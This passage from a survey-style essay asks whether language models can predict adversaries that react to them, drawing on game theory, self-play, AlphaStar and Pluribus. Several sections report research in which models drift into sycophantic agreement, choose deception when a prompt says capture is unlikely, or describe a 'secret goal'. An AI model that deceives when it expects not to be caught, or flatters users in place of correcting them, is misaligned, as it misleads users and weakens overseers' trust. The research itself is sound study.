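All the players must also consult the same oracle, which is a harder condition to meet. Different reflective oracles can give different answers where the definition doesn't fix one, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It seems least reasonable for an adversary, who gains nothing by making itself easier to predict.

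### Agents that predict their own actions

The players so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict both their own actions and their observations. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two AI systems might be similar because they are copies of the same base model, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions to the same task.

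This changes what counts as a best response. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes there is a probability r that the other player will make the same choice it does, then cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. In standard game theory defecting is always better, because one player's choice has no effect on the other's.

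Similarity is less useful to an agent that wants to differ from its opponent. If an evader in matching pennies believes that the matcher will choose the same side as it does with probability 0.9, it expects to lose 90% of the time whichever side it shows. It has learned that it is predictable, but it has no reason to prefer either side. To do better, it would need a source of randomness that the matcher doesn't share.

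Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs need not reflect how similar the agents really are.

To give the agents a grain of truth, the paper combines reflective oracles with a prior over all computable universes that favours those with short descriptions. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, so the prior favours it. These idealised agents are even further from practice than the players above. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to AI agents built on language models, which also predict observations and actions with a single model. But the resemblance doesn't give such a model a grain of truth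 about the opponents it meets.

### Settling on the least bad wrong model

A learner whose hypotheses leave out the real opponent still ends up believing something. According to a theory that the economists Esponda and Pouzo published in 2016, it settles on whichever of its wrong models fits the data best. The data depend in turn on how the learner behaves. If it takes each action a with probability π(a), the best-fitting model is

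$$\theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

where Q(· | a) gives the true probabilities of the consequences of action a, and Q_θ(· | a) gives the probabilities according to model θ. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the learner's behaviour produces data that favour a particular wrong model, and this model makes the same behaviour look optimal.

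Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors sees each of the learner's moves before replying, and always beats it. The learner considers only models in which the opponent's move doesn't depend on the learner's. If the learner keeps playing paper, it sees only scissors, concludes that the opponent always plays scissors and switches to rock. It then sees only paper, switches to scissors, and never settles on a move.

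If the learner instead plays each move a third of the time, it sees each reply a third of the time. The best-fitting model is then an opponent who plays at random. Every move is equally good against such an opponent, so the learner has no reason to change. It expects to break even but loses every round. An alarm like the one Alon and colleagues proposed would soon go off, but the learner would still have no model that explained its losses.

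*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that learn from people's approval. In its main example, a model can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and each response has its own probability of winning approval. But the model can only represent a trade-off, in which agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ.

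Suppose the true probability of approval is 60% for agreement and 80% for honesty. A model that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. A model that is always honest gets 80%, estimates that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. Both habits are equilibria, although honesty gets approval more often. If the true probabilities are 30% and 40%, neither habit is stable, because either one gets approval less than half the time, so the model estimates that the other would do better. The model is certain to settle on honesty only if honest answers get approval more than half the time and agreement gets it less than half the time.

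Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval probabilities. In each run, a model made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of the last ten. The models were reliably honest in roughly the region the theory predicts. When both kinds of answer usually won approval, the results varied widely between runs, and some models got stuck agreeing. When both usually failed, the models switched between them the most.

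These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the models hold the one-dimensional belief it assumes. A model that simply repeats an answer that won approval and changes one that didn't would also switch often when both answers usually fail, and repeat the same answer in long streaks when both usually succeed.

A second experiment offered the models a choice between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was caught. Deception has the higher expected value only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. System prompts gave the models different beliefs about this risk.

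| Belief set by the prompt | Range of risk it stands for | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0% to 10% | Deceived almost every time, even when capture was nearly certain |
| Conflicted | 10% to 60% | Deceived less as the real risk rose, but often continued above 45% |
| Pessimistic | 90% to 100% | Almost never deceived, even when there was no risk |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the range of beliefs a model can hold matters more for safety than the real risks it faces. The experiment shows that a prompt can outweigh 50 rounds of contrary evidence, but the models may have been following the prompt. It doesn't show that ordinary training leaves a model unable to believe it could be caught. In both experiments, the approval probabilities and the chance of capture also didn't change in response to the model. The experiments are therefore evidence about learners with wrong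 models, and only indirectly about learners facing a reactive adversary.

### What players can still predict

Foster and Young's theorem applies to players trying to predict each other's next move, but their average play can still be regular. In the game between the two players who believe in biased coins, the evader's share of heads approaches one half even as its runs get longer. Foster and Young note that this happens whenever players of matching pennies respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves. An outside observer could forecast the average without being able to forecast the next move.

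The theorem also requires both players to be perfectly rational. A matcher who noticed the evader's runs in that game could beat it in most rounds, because the evader would keep using its simple rule. As with level-k reasoning, the matcher only needs to reason one step further than its opponent. The theorem guarantees only that at least one player fails, so the other may succeed.

The impossibility depends on players who pursue even the smallest advantage. If both players in the proof's version of matching pennies flip fair coins, each earns at most λ/2 less per round than it would with its best response. With stakes of 1 and a λ of 0.01, that is at most 0.005 a round. Players willing to accept that loss could forecast each other's probabilities perfectly, although the forecasts would not help either of them win.

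Many games don't have the structure of matching pennies. For example, if each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, both can easily predict the outcome. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game by adding normally distributed noise to the payoffs, but they prove only that prediction fails with some positive probability, which may be tiny. The probability is positive because large enough noise could turn any game into one like matching pennies.

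The players in the theorem know only the distribution from which each other's payoffs were drawn, and they learn only from observed actions. *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning*, a later paper on the same subject, calls the result an "uncertainty principle" because it depends on enough uncertainty about the other players' payoffs. If both players know that the prize is a dollar, each can work out the equilibrium and correctly forecast the other's probabilities.

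A player who can read the opponent's code also falls outside the theorem. If both players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither simulation finishes. A fraudster who has a copy of a bank's detector avoids this problem as long as the detector doesn't simulate the fraudster.

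## Whether predicting a corpus teaches a system to predict adversaries

The players in the impossibility theorem learn about each other only from each other's moves. A language model starts with much more, because it has trained on a vast record of how other people competed, bargained and deceived. Critics of this training argue that the record still can't prepare a model for an opponent who reacts to the model itself. Their argument runs as follows:

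1. Recorded text does not respond to the model that trains on it.
2. So an adversary's response to this particular model is not in the text.
3. Text records what people did, but often omits the private information and plans behind it.
4. So a low log loss on the text puts no limit on the model's error when it predicts how an adversary will respond to it.

The first step is true by the definition of corpus prediction, so the dispute is about the rest.

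### Responses to other people

A corpus is full of people responding to one another, in chess games, histories of wars, court records of frauds and transcripts of negotiations. A history might describe a general who expected an ambush and took another road. A model that predicts such text well has had a lot of practice at predicting reactions, but the text was written before the model existed, so none of them were reactions to the model itself. This is similar to the position of a chess player who has played many games but is now facing a new opponent.

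How well this practice carries over depends on how closely the model's situation resembles the ones in the records. Trivedi and colleagues doubt the resemblance will be close, because large-scale use of capable AI creates unprecedented situations, and nobody can observe beforehand how people will behave once they know about the system. As an extreme case, they imagine an AI that can predict every sequence of events except those that include the response to its own deployment.

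One difference between an AI agent and the people in its corpus is that a swindler can try a thousand versions of a story on copies of the agent and keep the one that works. A human clerk would become suspicious long before the thousandth attempt, so the corpus has few accounts of anyone doing this to a clerk.

Newer corpora fill part of the gap because they include accounts of earlier models and how to trick them, but these accounts can quickly go out of date. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved alike in competitive games, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tendencies also shifted unpredictably between versions of a model. A model that learned from its corpus how people exploited its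 predecessor may therefore expect different tricks from the ones people will use against it.

### What the text leaves out

Ankit Maloo writes in a February 2026 essay that "text is the residue of action." When an investor publishes a case for buying a share, the article doesn't show how much the investor has staked, how they timed their purchases to avoid attention, or what they would do if the price fell tomorrow. Maloo concludes that models learn the language of strategy better than its dynamics.

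Predicting text rewards a model for inferring facts the text omits, as long as those facts affect what comes later. Suppose a transcript breaks off just as a seller receives a low offer. Half of all sellers are desperate and accept such offers 90% of the time, while the other half are patient and accept them 10% of the time. A model that can't tell the two types apart forecasts a 50% chance of acceptance and has a log loss of 1 bit. A model that can use the earlier messages to tell them apart averages 0.47 bits. Training therefore pushes the model to infer the seller's type, even if it is never stated in any transcript.

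Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this reasoning to whole characters. They give the example of a story, written partly by a language model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that David wants the job himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model learns to simulate *personas*. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas (2022) and the pseudonymous janus, who wrote the essay "Simulators" (2022).

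There is some evidence that models reuse what they learn about characters. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found internal features that are active when a model reads about secretive or sycophantic people. When the researchers artificially activated these features, the AI assistant itself became secretive or sycophantic.

This reply has limits. Training rewards a model for inferring a secret only if the secret leaves some trace in the text. A model that guesses the investor's plan for a crash gains nothing if the plan is never needed or mentioned. The personas also come from people's writing, which has stock villains. In another example from Marks and colleagues, researchers made Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence that began by mentioning its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. A model that expects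 adversaries to behave as they do in stories may be bad at predicting those that behave differently.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured how much models infer about hidden facts by using linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activations to test whether the activations contain a given piece of information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player secretly doesn't know a word the others share. In four of five tests, the probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models reported them when asked.

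A probe might be doing the inference itself instead of reading it from the model. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by fitting the same kind of probe directly to the history of the game. This second probe did nearly as well as the first at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which takes little more than counting. It was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium of the game, so for these the first probe was relying on inference done by the models.

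The models did worse when they had to combine several inferences. In one test, the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played each action, and probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent had separate habits for "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

The last step of the argument is that low log loss doesn't limit the error in predicting an adversary's response. Suppose a company trains an AI purchasing agent on transcripts of human buyers negotiating with suppliers, who refuse 30% of discount requests. The agent usually gives in after one refusal. Suppliers might treat it like any other buyer and refuse 30% of its requests, or they might have noticed this habit and refuse 95%. The transcripts are the same in both cases, because they all predate the agent.

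Two predictors could both forecast a 30% chance of refusal for human buyers. One also forecasts 30% for the agent. The other predicts that suppliers will exploit the agent and forecasts a 95% chance of refusal.

| Forecast for the agent | Log loss on the transcripts | Log loss if suppliers treat it normally | Log loss if suppliers exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.68 bits |
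| 95% | 0.88 bits | 3.05 bits | 0.29 bits |

A developer comparing them by log loss on the transcripts would have no reason to prefer either one, and more transcripts of human buyers would not help.

In the worst case, suppliers always refuse the agent in one world and never refuse it in the other. Even a predictor with the lowest possible loss on the corpus then can't guarantee a better result than always predicting 50%. The same is true against the adversary who waits for the forecast.

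This reasoning is valid, but it applies to every prediction about something new. Two worlds could also agree on everything up to today and differ on whether the sun rises tomorrow. Any predictor has to go beyond its data by assuming that some worlds are likelier than others, and a corpus can give it good grounds for doing so. Many books and articles describe sellers who took advantage of a predictable buyer, so a model that has learned from them should take seriously the possibility that suppliers will do the same, even before it has dealt with one. Low log loss therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions of an adversary, but the predictions may still be good, and experiments are needed to find out.

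The agent can also learn as it negotiates, because language models adapt to what they read within a conversation. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that suppliers exploit it. Each refusal is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, times as likely if they do as if they don't, so three refusals in a row raise the probability to 78%. This works only if the agent has already considered that suppliers might exploit it and has a record of its earlier negotiations. A supplier who understood the agent's reasoning could also keep the agent's suspicion low by occasionally granting a small discount.

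### Grading messages by how they read

After training a model to predict text, developers tune it to give answers that people, or a scoring model that imitates people, rate highly. Maloo argues that this tuning makes the model worse at handling adversaries, because raters judge a message by how it reads, not by what the recipient does next.

He gives the example of an employee who needs feedback from Priya, an overworked designer, and asks ChatGPT to write to her. The draft is friendly and says there is no rush. A friend thinks it is perfect. A colleague who knows Priya says she will put the request below everything with a deadline, and suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday. A rater who sees only the message, like the friend, lacks the colleague's knowledge of Priya.

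Maloo thinks the same weakness does more harm against an adversary, which Priya is not. A model told to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently, so the other side can test it with an extreme opening offer or a bluff, find the pattern and exploit it. He thinks good prompting can get a model to identify the people involved, simulate their reactions and choose a move that holds up against them. But he thinks prompting cannot enable it to notice that a situation that looks friendly is a contest.

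Maloo also says that a model can't observe that someone is testing it, which seems too strong. The tests are part of the conversation, and training text about negotiation includes people testing each other. Whether models detect the tests and respond well enough is again an empirical question.

Maloo proposes grading models on results, such as whether Priya sent the feedback or whether the negotiator gave away too much. He concedes that this is hard, since nobody knows whether an email was good until the negotiation is over. Developers already use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, but writing a mathematical proof or a computer program doesn't involve an adversary who reacts to the model. Reinforcement learning addresses Maloo's objection only when the results depend on other agents who react.

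His claim about preference tuning has some experimental support. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in two matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history and recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" or "reject" as the next word. They then calculated the correlation between these probabilities and people's decisions.

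| What the models predicted | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Base models still won about five times as often whether both models in a pair received the same plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do made no difference. The base models' advantage was larger for bigger models.

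Shapira and colleagues think that post-training makes models predict what people approve of instead of what they do. In a game played once, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, so this bias helps. Over many rounds people retaliate, bear grudges and build reputations. The effect has a simple mathematical form if developers maximise ratings while penalising departures from the base model. The best policy is then

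$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability of response x, r(x) is its rating, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model expects cooperation 60% of the time and retaliation 40% of the time. If cooperation rates 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the odds of cooperation rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The tuned model then expects retaliation only 8% of the time. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other mechanisms.

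The experiment supports Maloo on preference tuning but counts against the broader argument about corpora. Models trained only on text did better at predicting people in repeated, partly competitive games. However, the people were playing against other language models and had finished before anyone made a forecast. The experiment therefore tests whether models can predict strategic people, but not whether they can predict people who are reacting to the predictor.

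### Patterns that disappear when someone exploits them

To show what can happen once such reactions begin, Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation services in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. Restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand. Although every system does what its developers trained it to do, by the end of the evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

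They use the term *endogenous non-stationarity* for changes that a system causes in its own environment through other agents' responses, as opposed to changes that would have happened anyway, such as the seasons. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the resulting difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance in use. They call optimisation *self-undermining* when the changes that raise the first lower the second:

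$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi_\theta)<0$$

Here J_train is the expected reward of the policy with parameters θ on historical data, J_deploy is its expected reward in use, and ∇ gives the direction in θ in which each increases fastest.

Suppose a trading program has found a pattern in past prices. On historical data, a trade of size θ earns θ. In the market, other traders notice large trades and react, which costs the program θ²/10, so it earns θ − θ²/10. Up to a size of 5, bigger trades earn more both on historical data and in the market. Above 5, bigger trades still earn more on historical data but earn less in the market. For example, increasing the size from 5 to 8 raises the profit on historical data from 5 to 8 but cuts the profit in the market from 2.5 to 1.6.

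Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation undermines itself whenever other agents' responses harm the system and are strong enough to outweigh its direct gain. The proof assumes both the harm and its strength, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The trading program did not have this problem below a size of 5. Trivedi and colleagues expect the usual methods to keep working in narrow domains where nobody has much reason to respond.

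One objection is that the system could learn to predict the responses too. A program that knew the formula for its real profit would stop at 5. Trivedi and colleagues answer this in a section called "Prediction Is Not Participation". Besides citing novelty, they point out that a forecast becomes an input to other people's decisions, and that sophisticated opponents will use this. For example, companies whose shares soared as "meme stocks" took advantage of the inflated expectations by issuing new shares. Trivedi and colleagues add that human, institutional and algorithmic behaviour can combine in too many ways to model.

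Prediction is still useful despite these serious difficulties. A developer can release a system to a few customers at first and observe how people respond, although a patient adversary may wait for the full release. A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of its own forecast, as the traffic service did with the bypass, but not against an adversary who waits for the forecast and does the opposite. The number of combinations matters less if the system needs only a summary. The trading program needs to predict how much the market as a whole will react, not what each trader is planning.

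Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even perfect prediction would not entitle an AI to impose outcomes on people, who need to be able to contest decisions that affect them. This argument is about who should decide, so it could be right even if AI systems were excellent at predicting their opponents.

### Playing well without predicting

Most experiments on language models in strategic games measure how well they play, which is weak evidence of how well they predict. In matching pennies, a player trying to match its opponent shows heads whether it thinks the opponent's chance of showing heads is 51% or 99%. A player can also win without predicting any particular opponent. Pluribus, a poker program that Maloo holds up as an example of adversarial skill, works out how it would act with every hand it might hold and balances its bets so that they reveal little about the hand it has.

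The same caution applies to poker and Werewolf, which Google DeepMind added in February 2026 to the games on which it compares AI models. Werewolf tests prediction more directly, because players try to identify one another's hidden roles through conversation. But the winner may still be better at lying than at detecting lies.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 players, ten of them simple programs such as tit-for-tat. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models gave a written reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

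In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2.2% of the time and finished with 16 of the 24 places. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and was eliminated. But Gemini did not need to predict its opponents to succeed. The prompt stated the 75% chance, and when a match will probably end after one round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

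The models' written reasons are more relevant. Two other language models checked a 10% sample of them for a hypothesis about what kind of player the opponent was. Of the reasons they agreed on, about three quarters contained one. This is evidence that models sometimes consider who they are playing. But Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't measure how often the hypotheses were right, and a much simpler program did at least as well. It considered only four possible opponents, updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule and made the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of a match ending after each round, it grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two.

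Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tried to infer how far ahead models reason from the moves they make. They had 22 models play 13 games 30 times each. They assumed that a player's depth of reasoning varies randomly around an average, τ, and that deeper reasoners choose the best option more reliably, then found the τ that best fitted each model's choices. For OpenAI's o1, τ was 4.7 in a competitive game and 0.14 in a prisoner's dilemma. The second number is hard to interpret as depth because every player with a depth above zero should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the estimate mostly reflects how often the model cooperated. Longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

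How a model plays is also a poor guide to how people will play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models play with fixed and changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners but only 28.5% with changing ones, presumably because a stranger can't repay a favour or punish a betrayal later. Most of the models did not follow this pattern. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with fixed ones (28%).

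### Measuring prediction directly

Researchers can test prediction directly by comparing a model's forecast with what the opponent does. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) did this with 91 AI agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. The agents bargained over sums of money or negotiated prices. A predictor received up to 16 of an agent's earlier games and forecast whether that agent would accept the next offer.

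One predictor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the games and answered directly. The researchers measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. In the negotiation game, it scored 49% with no earlier games in its prompt and 79% with 16, so it could learn a good deal about an unfamiliar agent from examples.

Another method did better, scoring up to 85% in the negotiation game. The researchers ran each situation through a much smaller language model, discarded its answer, and passed its internal activations to a separate statistical model. The comparison with Gemini isn't entirely fair, because the statistical model was also trained on thousands of other agents' decisions, which Gemini wasn't given. But without the activations the statistical model scored about 80%, so they helped. As with the probes of Sobotka and colleagues,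 the language model's internal state contained information about the opponent that its answers didn't fully reflect.

The students' agents were unfamiliar, but they did not respond to the predictor. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) is the closest test of predicting agents that react to being predicted. It uses matching pennies, presented as hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wants to match and the hider wants to differ. Each match lasts 50 rounds, and a player gains or loses 1 point per round. The most sophisticated of the main opponents models how the other player learns and adjusts its moves to that. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers know the exact probability of each move and what the opponent expects the language model to do, so they can score forecasts of both against the true values.

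They found that a model's play can improve while its predictions stay poor. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves and had it play the sophisticated opponent. As seeker, it went from losing by an average of 13.5 points a match to winning by 2.3. As hider, it still lost, but by 1.2 points instead of 14.4. In a small test on recorded games, a similarly trained model still forecast the opponent's moves less accurately than a constant forecast of 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

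Training the model directly on the opponents' probabilities worked much better, reducing the error from 0.081 to 0.010, as long as the prompt described the type of opponent and its settings. When the researchers removed the description, so the model had to identify the opponent from the history, the error rose more than fourfold. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced this error by 32%, but worsened predictions of the simplest adaptive opponent.

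They also tested a leading commercial model, GPT-5.4. When they gave it the opponent's exact rules, it could follow the calculation almost perfectly. They then asked it to estimate, from the history alone, what the opponent expected it to do next. This estimate distinguishes a predator model from an ordinary opponent model. GPT-5.4's mean squared error was 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%.

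In a separate test on 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's expectation, and 96% of the time when given the true value. So GPT-5.4 could use a predator model it was given, but had trouble building one from play. The evidence comes from a few dozen matches of one game, and the decisive tests used recorded games, in which the opponent could not react. More capable models have appeared since and may not have this weakness.

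Sobotka and colleagues traced the difficulty to acting on a prediction rather than making one. In their repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, probes recovered a good estimate of that strategy from the models' activations. The best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

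Giving the models their own estimates in the prompt changed how they played but did not reliably increase their winnings, whereas GPT-5.4 improved. These models were older and weaker than GPT-5.4, and they were told to reply with a single letter, which may have left them little room to work out a best response. Their estimates also became less reliable as the repeated games went on. By round 10, the agreement between their belief updates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. This would especially hurt them against an opponent who changes strategy late.

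A language model's adversary has an easier task, because it can study the model in advance. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. From only five to ten trial scenarios, they could explain on average about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios, and up to 70% in the best case. They also found that models cooperated as readily with a stranger as with a copy of themselves if they had equal reason to think that it would choose as they did. An adversary who knew this could try to win a model's cooperation by convincing it that they think alike. The forecasts support Maloo's complaint that language models are easy to read, at least when, as in this study, the models are not trying to be unpredictable.

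## Training against opponents that adapt

A corpus contains no replies to the model's own moves, but developers can generate them by having the model play against an opponent that reacts to it. They must then decide where this opponent comes from and how to score the model's play. These choices determine which adversaries the model meets in training and learns to handle.

### Four training objectives

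Let u(π, σ) be the average winnings of a policy π against an opponent's policy σ, and let σ(π) be the policy that an opponent adopts after seeing π in action. The main options are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{log loss on records:} \quad & \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(a \mid s)\big] \\
\text{return against a fixed opponent:} \quad & \max_\pi \; u(\pi, \sigma) \\
\text{return against an adapting opponent:} \quad & \max_\pi \; u(\pi, \sigma(\pi)) \\
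\text{worst-case return:} \quad & \max_\pi \; \min_\sigma \; u(\pi, \sigma)
\end{aligned}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, these objectives produce four different players. In this example, the records and the fixed opponent both come from the bot that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The adapting opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the learner's last move.

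| Objective | Source of the opponent | What the training rewards | Adversaries left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on records | Whoever played the recorded games | Forecasting 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors | Anyone who reacts to the learner |
| Return against a fixed opponent | The developer, who picks the bot | Always playing paper, for 0.25 a round | Anyone who plays differently from the bot |
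| Return against an adapting opponent | The developer, who picks the rule for adapting | Playing rock, scissors and paper in rotation, for 1 a round | Anyone who adapts by another rule |
| Worst-case return | The rules of the game, which define every possible opponent | Playing each move a third of the time, for 0 a round | Anyone who can act outside the rules |

The learner that rotates its moves earns the most in training, but an opponent who spots the rotation beats it every round, so it is as exploitable as a learner that always plays paper. Maximising the worst-case return avoids this, and in a zero-sum game that is the same as minimising exploitability. In a large game, developers can't check every possible opponent, so they approximate the worst case with a changing collection of opponents.

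### Self-play and its cycles

The easiest adapting opponent to obtain is a copy of the learner. In *self-play*, the learner starts by playing at random against this copy. After each batch of games, the training algorithm makes actions that led to wins more likely and actions that led to losses less likely. The copy receives the same update, so the learner always faces an opponent about as good as itself.

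The learner can keep beating its previous version without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every round, yet the fourth is identical to the first.

*Fictitious self-play* prevents this by training each new version against the average of all earlier ones. After one version that played rock and three that played paper, scissors earns 0.5 a round and paper earns 0.25, so the next version plays scissors. As with the two players who believed in biased coins, the runs of each move get longer while the overall shares even out, here at one third each. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to a Nash equilibrium. The newest version still plays a single move and is easy to beat, so a developer who wants an unexploitable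 player has to use the average of all versions.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Many strategies beat one another in cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the game.

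AlphaStar began by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games. It then played against other agents, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. The human games mattered because random experiments rarely discover a new strategy. An agent that is good with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, so training would discourage aircraft long before the agent learned to use them.

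The main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players, with harder opponents chosen more often. If x is an agent's chance of beating a past player, the training system picked that player with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an agent that beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would meet them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. This rule keeps bringing back a rare strategy that beats the agent until the agent learns to beat it, whereas a plain average over hundreds of past players would give that strategy little weight. The last 15% of games were against past exploiters and players that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

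*Exploiters* are agents trained to find weaknesses. A main exploiter played against the main agents and could use a strategy that would lose to almost any other opponent. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitated policy. League exploiters trained against every past player, looking for strategies that beat them all.

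Vinyals and colleagues trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, which produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar's average rating on the public game server was higher than those of 84% of human players after imitation alone, and 99.8% after league training. The main exploiters became less successful during training, and the main agents improved against separate test opponents that followed particular human strategies.

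This suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, though they may still have had some. AlphaStar played the public under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

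Brown and Sandholm (2019) observed in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that people had learned to beat a Dota 2 program and an earlier version of AlphaStar after gaining experience against them. The pair suggested that this was because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

### How Pluribus hides its hand

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned entirely by playing against copies of itself, using a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more each alternative would have won. It can do this because it has access to the strategy of every copy at the table. If the player folded and lost $100 when calling would have won $300, the program adds $400 to the "regret" for calling in that situation.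 It then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy produced by this method converges to a Nash equilibrium. With six players, convergence isn't guaranteed, and an equilibrium strategy might not protect a player anyway, because the others may be playing a different equilibrium.

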